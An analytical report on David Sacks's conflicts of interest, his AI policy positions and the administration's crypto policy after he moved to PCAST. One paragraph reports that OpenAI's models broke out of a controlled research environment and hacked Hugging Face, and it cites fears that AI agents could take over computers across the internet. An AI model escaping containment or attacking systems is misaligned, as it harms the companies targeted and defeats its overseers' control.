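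This is a good reason to hire an investor, but a weaker one for letting him keep his investments, since Sacks kept his knowledge of AI after selling his shares in xAI and Meta. Stakes in private start-ups are harder to sell, though, and for a partner, having to give them up might mean having to leave his firm. Few successful investors would accept that for a part-time, unpaid job.

The expertise argument also fits the advisory-committee waiver better than the ones Sacks received. Section 208(b)(3), which covers advisory committees, allows a waiver when the government's need for a person outweighs even a serious conflict. Sacks's waivers fell under section 208(b)(1), which required the White House to find that his interest was too small to matter and made need only a secondary consideration.

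Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposes Sacks's AI policies, told NPR that he had a "bigger problem" with Sacks's judgment than with his investments.

### What changed in March 2026

The rules that now bind Sacks depend on his legal status. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), he revealed on 26 March that he was no longer a special government employee. If this is also true of his work for the council, section 208 no longer applies to him. But he was explaining why he had to stop being czar, and may not have been referring to his role as co-chair.

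The ethics laws for special government employees do not bind advisory committee members who represent an outside group, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Appointment to Advisory Committee as "Representative" versus SGE* (2003). Sacks would therefore also be exempt if he sat on the council as a representative, but that would be an odd status for a co-chair who can assign work to the whole council.

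If Sacks is still a special government employee, the exemption for committee members would help him less than it helps a salaried executive. A venture capital partner typically earns a share of the profits from his firm's investments, which looks more like ownership than a salary. Sacks could not safely rely on his old waivers, because the White House wrote them for the Special Advisor's duties.

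No new waiver or financial disclosure for Sacks's council work appears to be public. Either may still exist, since many temporary officials file confidential disclosures and agencies often release waivers only on request.

Leaving the czar's post made it easier for Sacks to invest, although section 208 had never generally banned him from doing so. As czar, he worked on AI and crypto policy nearly every day, so buying into almost any company in either industry risked a new conflict of interest. As co-chair, he would face that risk only when the council took up a matter that affected a company he had invested in. If he is not a government employee, section 208 does not limit what he can buy or advise on.

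Little is known about what he has done with this freedom. In July 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* listed the weapons maker Anduril and the AI coding company Replit among Craft's investments. It also reported that Craft had exited BitGo in 2026, but not whether this was before or after Sacks left the White House.

### An example: advice on chip exports

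Suppose PCAST considers advising the Commerce Department to loosen its licensing rules for exports of advanced AI chips, and one member, a special government employee, has money in AI companies. The recommendation is narrow enough to be a particular matter because it focuses on the companies that make and buy the chips, whereas a report in favor of American leadership in technology would probably be too broad. Drafting or debating the advice would count as taking part, even though the council cannot change the rule itself.

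Whether the member may do so depends on what he owns. The table uses the 2009 limits, which also cover shares owned by his spouse and minor children.

| The member's interest | May he work on the recommendation? |
|---|---|
| A salary from a chip company, but no shares | Yes, unless the rule would affect his employer in a special way |
| $20,000 of shares in each of two listed chip companies | Yes, because he is within both limits |
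| $30,000 of shares in one listed chip company | Not without a waiver, unless he first sells at least $5,000 worth |
| A stake of any size in a private chip start-up | Not without a waiver, unless he first sells it |
| A stake in a private software company that uses AI | Only if the effect on the company is too remote or speculative to count |

Even the salaried employee could have a problem under the ethics rules if he worked for Nvidia. The regulations give the example of a grant program that is open to every university, though only two or three could realistically win. The program affects those few universities in a special way, and a policy on AI chips could affect Nvidia in a special way because it dominates the market.

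The rules become stricter if the council gives advice on a single sale, such as a license for Nvidia to supply a named company in the Emirates. Because that matter involves specific parties, the exemption for a member's employment no longer applies, and the limit on his shares in those parties falls to $15,000 in total.

Software companies are the hardest case for an investor like Sacks. The New York Times argued that spreading Nvidia's technology would expand the AI industry and so help his investments. For most start-ups, that effect is probably too indirect to count as a direct effect under the rules. But if higher exports left fewer chips for American companies, a start-up that rents a lot of computing power might soon face higher costs, which could count. Section 208 covers losses as well as gains, so a member with a stake in that start-up could have a conflict even if he argued for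 exports that would hurt his investment.

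## What Sacks argues about AI policy

The Revolving Door Project accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to benefit industry, and critics can easily attribute his views to his investments. But he has also defended those views in public, and his investments don't by themselves make his arguments wrong.

Broadly, Sacks argues that the United States is racing China to lead in AI and is only a little ahead, and that regulation would slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones. He says the dangers that might justify regulation are exaggerated, often by large AI companies that would gain from strict rules, and that the law already holds developers responsible for unsafe products. He concludes that the country should have one light federal standard that overrides state laws on AI.

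### The race with China

In January 2026 Sacks said that pessimism at home could lose the United States the AI race, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. By May, according to a Fortune headline, he had said that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". In June he told Fox Business that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could cost it the lead.

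Sacks thinks even a small lead matters because technology markets reward size. In an interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt, he compared the AI race to competition between app stores. Developers write for the biggest platform, which makes it bigger and creates "powerful lock in", so anyone who falls behind finds it hard to catch up.

Delay is therefore the cost of regulation that worries him most. In August 2026 he wrote on X that a new regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices, notorious for their lines, where Americans get driver's licenses. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

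A review that delayed every new American model by three months would use up a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead only if research stopped during the review. A company can train its next model while officials test the last one. Customers and outside developers would still have to wait, though, which would be a real loss if Sacks is right that the largest ecosystem wins.

China also regulates AI. Kahn pointed out that its rules on data labeling and on identifying AI-generated content are stricter than American ones, and Chinese companies must also register many public chatbots with the authorities before launch. Sacks is right that the two countries' constraints differ. The Chinese rules largely aim to control information, while the main American proposals concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. But Chinese developers also have to satisfy regulators,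 so Sacks cannot count all of any American delay as an advantage for China.

Kahn added that the United States won the Cold War with strict rules on nuclear material. The comparison is of limited help because the United States did not need millions of customers to adopt nuclear material.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises a harder objection. He agrees with Sacks that the United States must stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Amodei thinks the lead makes it possible to be careful, while Sacks thinks it is too small to risk. Who is right depends on how quickly China would close the gap while American companies slowed down, which depends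 partly on how many advanced chips it can get.

### Selling chips abroad

Sacks favors wide exports of American AI chips, again because of ecosystems. If a friendly country builds its data centers with Nvidia's chips, its engineers will learn Nvidia's software and its companies will probably use American models. If Washington refuses to sell, the country can turn to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, which would use the income to improve its chips. He therefore opposed a rule from Biden's last days in office that would have capped chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, the month Sacks negotiated the deal with the United Arab Emirates.

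Sacks's opponents reply that computing power is the scarcest input to AI, so exporting chips gives away the American lead. Amodei's view of AI rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists export controls on chips among the measures that Anthropic and other safety advocates had long supported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he called for the United States to work with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

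Critics of the Gulf deals also worried that the chips would end up in China. Sacks replied in 2025 that a rack of AI servers weighs about two tons, so inspectors can visit the data center and count the racks. This argument addresses smuggling reasonably well but not remote access, since a Chinese company could rent computing power from a Gulf data center without moving any chips.

The case for exports is weaker still when the customer is in China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip, to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Within days, Sacks told Bloomberg that China appeared to be rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. If so, the Chinese government is deliberately avoiding the lock-in that his argument relies on. Any chips it did accept would take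 some business from Huawei, but they would also immediately add to China's computing power when the American lead is a matter of months.

### Whether the dangers are exaggerated

On 9 August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. "Doomer" is a mocking term for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Many of those narratives predicted that one company's model would improve itself so fast that nobody else could catch up. Sacks wrote that five major American companies were instead competing closely, which kept any of them from gaining too much power.

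According to Fortune (2025), Sacks also expected power to stay dispersed because open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would limit monopolies. He thought general-purpose models would also leave plenty of specialized work for start-ups, so no single superintelligence would capture all the value.

Sacks fears that AI poses an "Orwellian" threat rather than an existential one. In November 2025, *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*, from the news digest Improve the News, presented the Republican version of this fear, in which state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" push developers to build political bias into their models and distort what people are told.

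Later developments have weakened parts of the August 2025 argument. Sacks had said that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and by his own account it did. On 14 September 2026 he described the industry to Bloomberg as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a summary of the interview by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Two dominant companies provide much less of a check than five. Amodei wrote the same month that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That is an early form of self-improvement, which Sacks had thought the evidence was against.

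OpenAI's models had also caused a serious accident in July 2026, when they broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, Kahn reported. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

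None of this seems to have changed Sacks's view of the public mood. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said that September in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. On 16 September he told a Politico event by video that he had seen "this fear-mongering playbook, over and over again" (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*). The previous week an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had announced his resignation, partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

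The claim that wealthy donors and advocacy groups manufactured the fear goes back at least to 2025. Adelstein disputed it in Fortune (2025), saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the risks that concern the billionaires. He added that if some rich people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn’t an argument against it". He is right, and the same objection applies to Sacks's talk of a playbook, which might explain why people are afraid but cannot show that they are wrong to be afraid.

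Sacks argues more convincingly that those who want new restrictions should have to prove the danger. He told Fox Business in June that he was open to evidence, and he accepted that Anthropic's Mythos model had the capabilities of a cyber weapon. That makes his position less dismissive than "panic" suggests. It also means that incidents like the one at Hugging Face should count as some evidence of danger.

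### Liability in place of approval

Sacks wants the courts to deal with unsafe AI. At the Politico event he said that developers were responsible for the safety of their products and would be "liable" if problems arose, and that no new regulation was needed. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, had written that big AI companies are subject to product liability for their models and could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe technology. Sacks told Bloomberg that he agreed with her.

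Under product liability law, people injured by a defective product can sue the manufacturer for damages. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful without making them wait for a permit or requiring officials to guess in advance which risks will matter. Amodei concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to make such decisions well, so he thinks binding rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024.

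One weakness of relying on lawsuits is that courts act only after someone has been hurt. A lawsuit also needs a victim who can show what caused the harm, which would be difficult if thousands of agents had attacked thousands of computers. And a company cannot pay out more than it has. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, could in theory pay for very large losses, although its value might collapse after a disaster. A start-up with $50 million can lose no more than that, whether its model does $100 million of damage or $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent the larger disaster.

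US law is also unsettled on how far product liability applies to software. In the European Union, by contrast, the law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove the company was negligent. But the EU uses liability alongside its AI Act, which puts safety duties directly on the developers of the most capable models.

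The scholar Dave Karpf distrusts both sides of this argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slowdown. Sacks might have made the same point, but Karpf concluded that companies competing for customers and investors cannot police themselves and need regulation to change their incentives. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that bank supervisors are effective only because they have "the force of serious government penalty" behind them. Sacks would say that a large damages award is also a serious penalty, though a private plaintiff has to win it first.

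### The quarrel with Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by stirring up fear, and he held it largely responsible for the surge in state AI bills. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are meant to restrain. It can happen without bribery or bad faith, because the cost of complying with a rule often depends little on a company's size. A law that cost each company $5 million a year, for example, would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million.

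The dispute resumed that August on *All-In*, when the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said anything like this. Sacks called the reported vision "hubristic" and repeated his accusation of regulatory capture.

Amodei answered in a post on X that Anthropic had tried to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help their smaller competitors. His main example was SB 53, a California law on frontier models that Anthropic supported, which he said "completely" exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. That is slightly overstated, because the law spares smaller companies its heaviest duties but still requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish some safety information and report serious incidents. His point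 mostly stands, since few start-ups come near that amount of computing, and the start-up in the example above would pay nothing.

Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the best models need so many chips. He thought open models help only a little, since whoever has the most chips can still make the most use of those models. He wrote that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect weak people better than mob justice does. Sacks replied that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

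Exemptions for small companies only partly answer the charge, because a challenger loses its protection once it catches up. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that qualified outside testers examine every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a dangerous release. The power to reverse a release is a particular problem for developers of open models, who cannot recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded. A company like Anthropic could withdraw a model because it sells access to models on its own servers.

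Sacks made a version of this objection on 21 August 2026, when he warned on his podcast of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks expected an industry body to begin with voluntary standards, which would then become compulsory, and he expected open models to suffer. Amodei had just endorsed an idea of this kind from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei says he wants the rules to "leave room for open-weights models". Whether they would depends on details that neither man had settled in public at that stage, such as how a regulator would treat a model that nobody can withdraw.

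The argument changed in September, when Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that parts of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

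Sacks responded within days, writing that if Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it, since they were the ones at the frontier. Constantin reported that he told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process to replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, which evaluates frontier models and which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. He complained to Bloomberg that the companies were treating safety as a bargaining chip rather than a basic duty they owed regardless.

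The complaint about bargaining is partly fair, since a company that believes its next model is dangerous should hold it back even if it gets nothing in return. But Sacks's advice leaves out a legal problem. Although a company can legally slow down on its own, two competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, depending on what they agree to and why. The exemption that Sacks mocked would remove that doubt. Each company also has good reason not to slow down first, because the other would take its customers.

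His answer is also hard to reconcile with his views on China. If a lead of six to nine months is too valuable to risk by making companies wait for testing, it is odd to tell the two leading American companies to slow down whenever they like. Perhaps he did not expect them to do it. Calling a bluff is a reasonable tactic against a rival he considers insincere, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both responded favorably to Amodei's plan, and Anthropic later let in outside evaluators.

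In November Amodei followed up with principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He wrote that a White House accord had by then recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

### One standard for fifty states

Sacks wants Congress to replace state AI rules with a single national one. A developer usually releases the same model across the whole country, so the strictest large state can in practice set the rules for everyone. Fifty different laws are also harder for a start-up to follow than for a company with a large legal department, which connects this argument to his charge of regulatory capture.

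His opponents mostly accept that a good federal law would be better than fifty state laws, but they object to removing the state laws before there is a federal one. Amodei recalled that early in 2026 most of the industry was pushing to override all state regulation with "no apparent federal approach either". Critics also fear losing protection against discrimination and faulty automated decisions, which many state laws address. Sacks replies that he wants a federal standard, not a vacuum, but the documents he helped shape in government or publicly supported show that he wanted the standard to contain little.

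| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years; the Senate removed it |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order on state AI laws | Set up lawsuits and funding threats against states |
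| 20 March 2026 | National AI framework | Asked Congress to override many state laws |

The moratorium was the broadest of the four. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill, and Sacks publicly supported it. Republican governors and state officials joined Democrats in opposing it. Senators tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Republican leaders tried and failed to include it in the annual defense bill that autumn.

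The AI Action Plan was launched three weeks after that vote. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) called the launch event a "surreal fusion of podcast and policy". Sacks, Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the plan's introduction. The plan recommended more than 90 federal actions, many of which match what Sacks says in public, such as removing regulations, encouraging open models, building data centers faster and exporting complete packages of American chips, software and models to allies.

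But the plan also included a role for government. It called for the Commerce Department's AI testing center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also called for research into how AI systems reach their decisions, checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA, and ways to verify where exported chips are. Sacks signed the plan, which is evidence that he does not oppose all government involvement.

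In the December order, Trump used powers that did not require Congress. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying the law might force AI models to give false results. The federal bill that Sacks and Kratsios had to draft could not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the states' own use of AI.

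The resulting March framework recommended that Congress protect children, people whose electricity bills might rise because of data centers, and artists whose voice or likeness AI might copy. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection but could not regulate the development of AI. Congress would leave AI oversight to existing agencies rather than create a new regulator.

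The framework recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law, which fits badly with Sacks's faith in the courts. If a criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might want to sue the developer for releasing the model without proper safeguards. Because most American product liability law is state law, a broadly worded federal law could block that lawsuit, and it would then be unclear what else would hold the developer accountable. A bill could avoid this problem by protecting ordinary injury claims, so the consistency of Sacks's position depends heavily on the bill's wording.

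Sacks's argument about regulatory capture is also hard to reconcile with a single national standard, because a company can more easily bend the rules in its favor when there is only one set of them. He could answer that a light standard offers little to capture, but the largest companies have lobbied for a national law that overrides the states.

As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have passed a general law overriding state AI rules, more than eight months after Sacks said it could pass a bill within months. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration can sue, but it has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. States have kept legislating. Amodei's June essay mentions AI transparency laws in California and New York, and an Illinois measure from early 2026, after Trump signed the December 2025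 order.

### Where Sacks accepts government action

In the September interview with Bloomberg, Sacks said he was open to limited, targeted rules, according to 凤凰网. He liked the idea of national standards for transparency and audits, as long as the auditors were independent and had no close ties to any AI company. Two days later, he said at the Politico event that new regulation was not needed. The remarks are hard to reconcile unless he uses "regulation" to mean something like an approval process, which would fit most of what he has said.

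If he does mean that, he and Amodei disagree less than their tone suggests. Both would have outsiders inspect the leading companies. If an inspector found something alarming, Amodei would let the government stop the release, while Sacks would let the company decide and leave the consequences to the courts.

He also accepts that the government can set conditions on the AI models it buys. The Action Plan recommended that agencies buy only from developers who keep their models objective and free of ideological bias. The recommendation follows from his fear of "Orwellian" AI, but it requires officials to judge which answers are biased. A future administration could use the same power to favor opinions he dislikes.

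Sacks objects most firmly to public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to give the federal government half of the leading ones. On 5 June 2026 Sacks wrote that he could "almost support" the bill as a "stupidity tax" on chief executives who had frightened the public with predictions of mass unemployment, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. But he opposed it because he thought it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He argued that a government that owned the AI companies could use their products to watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behavior, and that the United States would not have won the AI race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

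Later the same day, Trump told reporters he was discussing a partnership in which the public might receive "pieces" of the companies. Altman had first suggested a public stake to Trump in early 2025. In the version under discussion, the companies would give up shares voluntarily and the returns might go to households as dividends.

Sacks's warning applies much better to Sanders's bill than to Trump's idea. Sanders wanted the government to be able to block company decisions that could harm Americans, and owning half the shares would give it great influence. A small non-voting stake would give the government income but very little control. It could still make officials reluctant to regulate companies whose profits they were distributing, which should concern people who want stricter rules more than it concerns Sacks.

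### How Kratsios's views compare

Kratsios agrees with Sacks on most of this and held similar views before Sacks entered government. In Trump's first term, he promoted guidance for agencies to weigh costs against benefits before regulating AI and to avoid needless barriers. In September 2025, he told a Senate subcommittee that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation. Later that month, at the United Nations, he rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally, a position that is hard to reconcile with the more ambitious forms of Amodei's third step.

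Kratsios's interests are broader, however. In speeches in the spring of 2025, he argued that American science and technology had slowed down over several decades and larger research budgets had not produced a matching increase in discoveries. He wanted the government to choose its research priorities more carefully and remove rules that stop people from building things. He sees AI as one part of that program, along with fields such as nuclear energy and quantum computing.

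Kratsios also speaks as a serving official, so his statements have to follow the president's policy and are a less reliable guide to what he thinks than Sacks's podcast remarks are to Sacks's views. Because the two co-chairs agree on AI, neither is likely to ask the council to design a licensing system. Kratsios has a much longer public record on research funding and the state of American science, subjects on which Sacks has said comparatively little.

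## What the move meant for crypto policy

As czar, Sacks chaired the group that coordinated the administration's crypto policy. He has no comparable job on the council, so Fox Business's claim that the council post expanded his role is hardest to defend for crypto.

Much of crypto policy concerns new forms of money. A stablecoin keeps a constant price because its issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. A central bank digital currency is digital money that the central bank owes to the holder, as it does with banknotes. Market-structure legislation settles which regulator oversees crypto trading and what rules exchanges and token sellers must follow.

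### The January 2025 order

Trump signed his first crypto order on 23 January 2025, the day he set up PCAST. Executive Order 14178, *Strengthening American Leadership in Digital Financial Technology* (2025), created the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets. The Special Advisor for AI and Crypto chairs the group, which is part of the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. The group's other members include the attorney general, the Treasury and commerce secretaries, and the chairmen of two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

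The agencies had 30 days to identify every rule and guidance document that affected crypto, and 60 days to recommend to Sacks which ones to rescind or change. The order left the final decision on each rule with the agency responsible for it. The group then had until July to send Trump proposals for regulating digital assets, including stablecoins.

In the same order, Trump prohibited agencies from creating or promoting a central bank digital currency, "except to the extent required by law". He described such currencies as a threat to privacy, financial stability and national sovereignty. The privacy concern is reasonable, since a central bank that ran everyone's digital money could watch or block payments, depending on the system's design. A later president could easily revoke the ban with a new order, just as Trump used this one to revoke Biden's 2022 order on digital assets.

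The working group published its report on 30 July 2025. Two of the questions it was supposed to study were already settled, because Trump had created a national store of cryptocurrency in March and Congress had passed a stablecoin law in July.

### How the bitcoin reserve works

Bitcoin is the oldest cryptocurrency, and its software limits the total supply to 21 million coins. In his order of 6 March 2025, published in the Federal Register, Trump argued that this scarcity gives an advantage to the first countries to build a reserve. He told the Treasury to create one from bitcoin the government had acquired through forfeitures and civil penalties.

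If a court orders a drug dealer to forfeit 1,000 bitcoin, for example, the government can return some to victims, use some for law enforcement or share some with state and local police. The rest goes into the Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, and the Treasury may not sell it. Other forfeited cryptocurrencies go into a separate Digital Asset Stockpile, which the Treasury has more freedom to manage.

The order also directed the Treasury and Commerce departments to find ways of acquiring more bitcoin that were "budget neutral" and cost taxpayers nothing extra. Selling another government asset to pay for the coins might meet that test, but borrowing the money probably would not.

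Trump's case for the reserve has gaps. A fixed supply supports the price only while people want to own bitcoin. An oil reserve is useful in a shortage because the government can release the oil, but the order forbids selling the bitcoin and does not explain how else the government would use it. Keeping coins the government already has is cheaper than buying them, but the government gives up the money it could raise by selling them.

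Sacks had only a small formal role in this. Agencies had to report their holdings to his working group as well as to the Treasury, but the Treasury controlled the accounts.

### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, the main crypto law from Sacks's time as czar, covers stablecoins intended for payments. The House passed it on 17 July 2025 by 308 to 122, according to Paul Hastings' *The GENIUS Act*, and Trump signed it the next day.

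U.S. Congress' *Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act* (2025) allows only approved companies to issue stablecoins in the United States. Anyone who knowingly takes part in issuing them without approval faces up to five years in prison. A company that sells 100 coins for $100 must keep at least $100 in safe assets, such as cash, bank deposits or Treasury debt due within 93 days, so it should be able to pay all its customers if they cash in at once.

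The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) describes the other protections. Issuers must publish regular reports on their reserves, and an accounting firm must examine the reports. If an issuer goes bankrupt, its coin holders have first claim on its assets. But they do not have federal insurance, and the capital rules for ordinary banks do not apply to issuers.

Banks can issue stablecoins through subsidiaries. Other companies can apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, or choose a state regulator if they have less than $10 billion in coins outstanding. If a federal regulator doesn't decide on an application within 120 days, the company is approved automatically.

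The act is stricter with publicly traded companies outside finance. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation must all agree that such a company would not endanger the banking or financial system. Meta would need their agreement to issue its own stablecoin. Mark Zuckerberg's seat on PCAST does not exempt the company, and neither Sacks's old post nor his new one gives him a vote on the decision.

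The regulators still had to write detailed rules after the act passed. The main framework takes effect after they finish or on 18 January 2027, whichever comes first, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

Congress also left a dispute over interest unresolved. If Treasury debt pays 4% a year, the reserves behind those 100 coins earn the issuer about $4. The act bars the issuer from paying interest to the coins' holders, but it does not stop a crypto exchange from paying interest to customers who keep stablecoins with it. Banks worry that people will move their savings out of ordinary accounts, leaving banks less money to lend. The exchanges want to keep offering interest because it attracts customers.

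When Sacks stepped down, lawmakers were working on a compromise for the market-structure bill, the most important piece of crypto legislation he left unfinished. On 30 March 2026 Paul Hastings reported that they had shown draft language to both industries and received mixed reactions.

### The market-structure bill

The bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. The SEC regulates shares and other securities, and companies that sell securities to the public generally must disclose a great deal about their business. The CFTC, a far smaller agency, mainly regulates futures and other derivatives. Whether a token counts as a security therefore affects both how much its buyers learn and which agency polices the market.

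Crypto policy can currently change with the president. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the SEC pursued crypto companies aggressively under Biden but has been much friendlier to them under Trump. A law would be harder for the next administration to reverse.

The bill would give most control to the CFTC. Critics saw this as a way for the industry to avoid close supervision, which its executives denied. Ryan VanGrack, vice chair of the crypto exchange Coinbase, told NPR that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without "clear regulatory oversight". That is a good argument for regulation in general, but a weaker one for this bill. A lenient law could protect investors better than an unclear one and still leave them worse off than a strict SEC would.

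The House had passed a version of the crypto bill in 2025, but the Senate had not acted by the time Sacks left the czar's post. Revell (2026) reported in *Trump crypto meeting signals US 'not going to slow down'* that Trump hosted crypto executives at the White House in August 2026 to discuss the bill, which he hoped to sign by September. Mueller (2026) interviewed Patrick Witt, the White House's main crypto aide, shortly before the Senate vote for *Trump adviser warns time running out on crypto bill*.

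On 15 September a motion to take up the bill failed by 49 votes to 50, 11 short of the 60 votes that contested bills normally need at that stage. The Senate had not voted on the bill itself, which was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis, who chairs the Senate's digital assets subcommittee, accused Democrats of rejecting the bill's safeguards for customers' funds, but the Senate did not vote on those safeguards separately.

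The bill appears to be no further along in early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

Sacks's departure probably did not cause the defeat. As FinTech Weekly noted in March, he had lost "the operational mandate to drive a specific legislative outcome", but Witt had stayed on and the president was pressing for the bill. NPR attributed the result to entrenched Democratic opposition, which Sacks would have faced too.

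### Who runs crypto policy now

Witt worked under Sacks as executive director of the President's Council of Advisers on Digital Assets, often called the crypto council. Hong (2026) reports in *Patrick Witt steps down as director of White House crypto council secretariat* that he oversaw talks on the Senate bill and reviewed plans to expand the bitcoin reserve. His temporary assignment ended in October 2026. Law360's *White House Crypto Aide Exits Role* notes that he left a month after the bill stalled, but that does not show that he lost the job because of it.

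The White House confirmed Witt's exit without announcing a successor and does not appear to have named one since. Within seven months, it had lost both the czar who set the direction of its crypto policy and the aide who handled the details.

It is unclear who chairs the working group now. The job goes with the title of Special Advisor, as Sacks's council seat does, so the same question arises for both. Executive Order 14178 does not provide for a deputy to take over if the post is vacant. The director of the National Economic Council would be an obvious substitute, since the group is part of that office and had to send its report to Trump through the director.

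Jay Clayton may not have inherited the crypto part of Sacks's old job, since his task force deals with AI.

A vacancy in the chair would matter less now than in early 2025, because the order's deadlines have all passed. Most of the remaining decisions belong to officials with their own legal powers. The Treasury and the banking regulators have to carry out the GENIUS Act. SEC chair Paul Atkins and CFTC chair Michael Selig can still change how their agencies treat crypto within existing law, but only Congress can give the CFTC the wider powers in the Clarity Act.

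### Whether the council widened Sacks's role

Fox Business supported its claim of an expanded role with a list of what the administration had done on crypto. Besides the two orders and the GENIUS Act, the list included the end of several SEC investigations and the defunding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Sacks called his "personal favorite". Because all of this happened while he was czar, it is good evidence that the old job involved a lot of crypto policy, but not evidence of whether the new one would.

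In the council's founding order, the White House named AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology as the technologies that defined the "new frontier". The word "crypto" appears there only in the title of Sacks's old post.

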